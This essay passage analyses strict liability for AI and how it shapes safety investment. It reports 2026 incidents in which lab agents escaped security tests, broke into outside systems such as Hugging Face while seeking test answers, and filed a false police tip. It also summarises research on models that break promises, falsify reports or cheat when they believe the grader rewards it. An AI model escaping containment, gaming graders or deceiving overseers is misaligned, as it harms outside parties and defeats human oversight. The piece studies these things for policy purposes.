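In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to a complaint summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Porcaro notes that OpenAI didn't realize its models were responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

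Other labs had similar incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In October, Anthropic revealed that an internal research agent had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) says that Anthropic did not tell the governments involved until months after the events, apparently because it had only then found them in its logs.

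Hugging Face bore much of the immediate cost because it had to investigate and repair the damage. The agents had also accessed five of its customers' datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million, but did not sue, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. By the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

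California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. Bonta argues that internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a lab's experiments (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026).

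This lawsuit's effect on OpenAI's incentives depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $400,000, a small fraction of what Delangue asked for. But California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement once for each person it reached, and at that rate each defendant would owe up to $2.5 billion for every million users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order.

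OpenAI had already made changes by then. In August it said it was setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. These are good precautions, but they make it harder for a model to escape a test environment without making it less likely to try. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. The state had issued a subpoena in September, so the company had reason to expect legal trouble.

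As with the chatbots, lawsuits were only one source of pressure. By early August, long before California sued, the bad publicity was costing OpenAI millions, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). After the visa and police incidents, the White House ordered Anthropic and other frontier labs to disclose known incidents immediately and help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on the labs.

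### Would a rule for operators cover testing?

Whether a strict liability law would cover a lab testing its own agent depends on how the law defines an operator. The European Parliament's 2020 definition fits such a lab. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defines deployers as organizations that serve models or applications to end users. An internal test has no end users, so a liability law that borrowed this definition would not cover the Hugging Face incident. A law limited to "automated decisions" might not cover it either, because breaking into a computer system isn't a decision about a customer.

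The EU's AI Act has a related gap. It exempts testing and development of AI before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test that was supposed to stay inside the lab counts as real-world testing once the model gets out.

A legislature could define anyone who runs an AI system as its operator, even during a test. For a lab that tests its own model, this would amount to strict developer liability. The rule would work much less well for outside evaluators. Porcaro mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model tried to break into the institute's own evaluation systems to find the answers. If the model had harmed a stranger instead, the institute would have had to pay as the operator, even though another company had trained the model.

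A government institute could probably afford this liability, but a small evaluation group could not. The small group might refuse to run the most dangerous tests, or run them only if the lab agreed to indemnify it. With that indemnity, the developer would bear the cost, as supporters of strict operator liability hope. Labs that want a credible outside evaluation would have a reason to offer one, though a lab that preferred not to know the results could refuse.

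### The proposals that followed

The incidents led politicians to propose liability for developers more than for ordinary operators. US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Liability for users would also cover operators, but the senators were concerned with misuse and hacking, not mistaken loan refusals.

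After the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman floated an idea similar to the liability act that Kim van Sparrentak wants in the European Parliament, according to Stanciuc. His framework would apply to companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This would avoid having to define an operator, because a lab would be covered as soon as it had such a model, even without customers. But it would not help the electrician, because a model can wrongly refuse a loan without being capable of cyberattacks.

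Altman's support is some evidence that labs don't see liability as ruinous, but OpenAI also has commercial reasons to like such a rule. Altman has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open-weight models. Liability for autonomous attacks could be harder on the developers of those models than on OpenAI, because they can't switch off the copies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its AI safety law after the incident. Stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

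Kahn raises the possibility that strict liability would push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A lab that had to pay for a bank's mistakes with the lab's model might prefer to make the loans itself, so it could control the data, settings and human checks. It would then be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, and would no longer need a contract with the bank to learn what its model's mistakes cost.

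## Whether the safety that operators pay for is alignment

Suppose the electrician's bank can switch suppliers and bargains well, so the damages it owes make it willing to pay the lab more for a better model. The lab will then spend money on safety, but mainly on the kind the bank wants, which is fewer wrong refusals. People who worry about much more capable models also want to know what a model's goals are, and whether it would still behave well if nobody could check its work.

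### What an operator would pay for

The table divides alignment investment into six kinds. It assumes a solvent operator that owes damages for all the harm its own system does.

| Investment by the lab | Does it lower the operator's damages? | Can the operator observe it? | Would the operator pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors on the operator's task | Yes | Mostly, by testing the model on its own cases | Yes, unless it can fix the errors more cheaply itself |
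| Refusals | Only if answering would lead to a claim against the operator | Yes | For those refusals, but not for others |
| Logs and monitoring | Often, though logs also help victims prove their claims | Yes | Sometimes |
| Explanations of single decisions | Slightly, if they help correct a decision in time | It can read them but can't tell if they are true | A little |
| Research into what a model is aiming at | Rarely, and perhaps only years later | Hardly | Very little |
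| Delayed or limited release | Only for faults that affect its own use | Yes | Rarely, because it can wait on its own |

An operator's interest in refusals can differ greatly from everyone else's. A travel agency benefits if its chatbot refuses to give legal advice, but it gains nothing if the chatbot refuses to help a stranger design a biological weapon, because the agency would never owe damages for such help. If training the model to refuse such requests also makes it refuse harmless questions from tourists, the agency would rather have less of that training.

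A lab that delays a release can lose its customers' goodwill. In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos-class model because of the potential for cyberwarfare. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in a Stanford interview introduced by McDowell (2026) that customers would have loved to use the model and that it was uncomfortable to refuse them. Strict operator liability would not have made them want the model less, since they would not have been liable for attacks by others. A bank that worries about faults in its own loan decisions can keep its old model for a few more months while everyone else gets the new one. If many operators did this, the lab would lose early sales and might test for longer before a release.

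### What business customers ask for now

Companies already have some reasons to want safe models, such as their reputation. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, conducted for the investment firm a16z. Anthropic had gained the most customers, and executives who preferred it for programming and data analysis consistently cited the models' rapid gains in capability. Just over half the executives said reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI, partly because accuracy and explainability made the models easier to trust. The results are only a rough guide, because a16z invests in OpenAI and did not sample the executives at random.

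People who build AI agents care a lot about reliability. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability and robustness, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Builders also limit what their agents can do. In 68% of cases the agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, and some agents can read data but not change it. These limits reduce harm without any work by the lab.

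A bank can put a price on reliability before it owes any damages. *READY or Not* (2026) gives a method for finding the cheapest amount of human review that makes an agent reliable enough for a particular job. In one comparison, one agent needed 39.2% human review to reach 76% reliability, and another needed 29.6%. If the bank got similar results on its 100,000 applications a year and each review cost €10, the second agent would save it €96,000 a year. Strict liability would probably make the bank choose a higher target, and it might then pay even more for an agent that needs less checking.

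Despite this demand, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability improved little over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose faster. The paper measures whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles small changes, can indicate when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids severe failures. All of these would matter to an operator that pays for mistakes.

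One possible reason is that many customers can't measure what they want. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies linked to a start-up accelerator. About 63% had low confidence because they lacked reliable ways to evaluate their systems, and 26% had no explicit criteria. A large bank is probably better equipped to evaluate its systems. Strict liability would give smaller operators a reason to start measuring, and labs would then gain more from improving their models.

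### Research that helps every lab

Gabriel Weil wants liability to be central to AI governance, but he writes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability alone is "not an effective tool for solving public good problems". A lab's discovery is a public good because other labs can use it without leaving the first lab with less of it, and the first lab can hardly use it without the secret getting out. Markets produce too little of such goods because whoever pays for them receives only part of the benefit.

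Suppose a lab could spend €30 million to find a way to detect a hidden flaw in the models of all five leading labs. The discovery would save the operators using each lab's models €20 million a year in damages for two years, or €200 million in total. But the other labs would copy it after six months. Until then, the lab could charge its customers at most €10 million extra, and afterwards they could get the same improvement elsewhere. The lab would lose at least €20 million, so it wouldn't do the research.

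Liability still helps a little here, because the lab couldn't charge anything extra if operators owed no damages. The research is already worth over six times its cost, but the lab can collect at most 5% of the benefit, so operators' damages would have to more than triple before the lab recovered its cost. Work on the bank's own loan decisions is easier to fund, because a rival can't easily copy an improvement that depends on the bank's data.

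Published research gives some idea of what labs do without such liability. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted by type 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked whether each type of work would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

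The largest share of the papers, 39%, was about training models on human feedback, which also makes them more helpful to customers. Interpretability accounted for 24%, although Delaney and colleagues thought most customers would hardly notice progress in it. They suggested that interpretability research helps companies recruit researchers and prepare for rules on explaining decisions, or that it reflects Anthropic's particular values, since Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers.

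Only 3% of the papers were about building systems that are safe by design, 1% were about "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise flawed in order to study them), and none were about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more from work in these areas in future. Labs don't publish all their research, and these figures are old. OpenAI has since helped with a study that uses model organisms, so companies can do such work even without a commercial motive.

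*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) also expects too little exploratory safety research, because it costs a lot upfront and competitors can use the results too. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, proposes requiring the leading labs to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual could fund research for all its members, so none of them would lose out when the others used the results.

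The American nuclear industry did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Plant operators set up an institute that inspects plants and does research, and their mutual insurer requires membership and uses the inspections to set premiums. But Trout accepts that an insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' existing products. The plan also works only if the labs are the insured parties. If strict operator liability made thousands of banks and shops buy insurance instead, persuading them to fund a joint laboratory would be much harder.

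### When the model learns what the test rewards

Operators can pay only for safety they can observe, and much of what they observe is test results. These results can mislead because of how labs train models. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated program, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both earn the same score as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

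*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a single capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

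In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | If it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | If it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
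| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial questions of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed much less during training.

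To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. The main limitation is that the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Safety training might also have changed the results, though Højmark and colleagues argue that such training could simply teach a model what graders reward.

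A customer might test only the copies that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. It would then prefer the late version, which broke its promise in 9% of cases, compared with 24% for the earlier one. But the late version would also be the more dishonest of the two if it came to believe that the grader cared more about finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues conclude that good scores on alignment tests may stop distinguishing aligned models from models that behave badly when nobody is checking.

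The study does not discuss liability, so applying it to operators is an inference. If banks and insurers pay more for models with good test results, labs have a reason to train until the results are good. That training could produce models that do their jobs better, but it could also produce models that have merely learned to score well on the tests, and buyers would have trouble telling the difference.

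Strict liability has an advantage over tests, because the bank pays for harm that actually happens. If a model passes every test and then refuses the electrician, the bank still owes €5,000. But damages measure only the harm that victims can prove. Suppose one model wrongly refuses 100 applicants a year and 80 of them can prove it, while another wrongly refuses 200 and only 60 can. The bank would owe €400,000 with the first model and €300,000 with the second, so it would choose the model that makes twice as many mistakes. A lab that trained its model to minimize the damages its customers pay could likewise produce one that makes more mistakes but fewer that victims can prove.

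### Harms that no operator pays for

Business customers would not be liable for some of the harm that worries alignment researchers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal is the operator, and the hospital is unlikely to collect much even if it identifies them. A bank that uses the same model owes the hospital nothing, so it has no reason to pay for safeguards against such attacks.

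Other harms are too diffuse to lead to claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. Weil gives the example of AI-generated misinformation that interferes with an election. He also describes a lab that publishes details of how it trained a model, which helps slower competitors catch up and pushes the leading labs to be less careful. Someone may eventually be harmed as a result, but Weil thinks the connection is too remote for a lawsuit against the lab.

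Public bodies can be operators too, but the law often protects governments from lawsuits. Weil doubts that removing this protection would help much, because officials respond more to political pressure than to financial cost. Strict liability would therefore put less pressure on an agency that wrongly stops people's benefits than on a bank that wrongly refuses loans.

Catastrophes are the most important omission. The damage would far exceed what operators own, so most of it would not affect what they pay for a model. Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophes from the analysis. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, but developers would pay them, and only if near misses occurred. Research into a model's aims would be the most useful way to find a danger that gives no warning, but such a danger might cost customers nothing until the catastrophe happened.

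### Commercial tools that also serve alignment

Supporters of operator liability can answer that reliability, logs and tested limits are part of alignment too. A model that ignores the bank's instructions isn't doing what it should, whatever the reason. Their best precedent is training on human feedback, which researchers developed as a safety technique and companies invested in heavily because it made models more useful. However, it rewards answers that people approve of, so it may also teach a model to seek approval.

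The labs' leaders say that safety attracts customers. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that businesses don't want models that invent facts or produce harmful outputs, and that until recently safety and business had been "100% in alignment". Fortune (2026) reports that her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, but its sales to businesses show that the emphasis hasn't driven them away. Daniela Amodei now sees a conflict over time, because capabilities are growing faster than the lab can work out the risks.

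If customers paid for better tools to look inside models, alignment researchers could use them too. A bank that wants to know whether its model's explanations are true needs a way to compare them with what happens inside the model, and researchers need the same thing to find out what a model is aiming at. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though its output didn't mention one.

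Liability could also do a lot of good without funding any discoveries. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. This supports holding someone liable, though some of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during labs' own tests, with no customer involved.

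Operators might also correct an imbalance in the labs' research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading AI companies and universities. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to problems in actual use, such as bias. Operators that had to compensate people like the electrician would pay for work on those problems. This need not reduce alignment research if the money let labs hire more researchers. But if experienced researchers are scarce, some alignment researchers might end up working on loan decisions instead.
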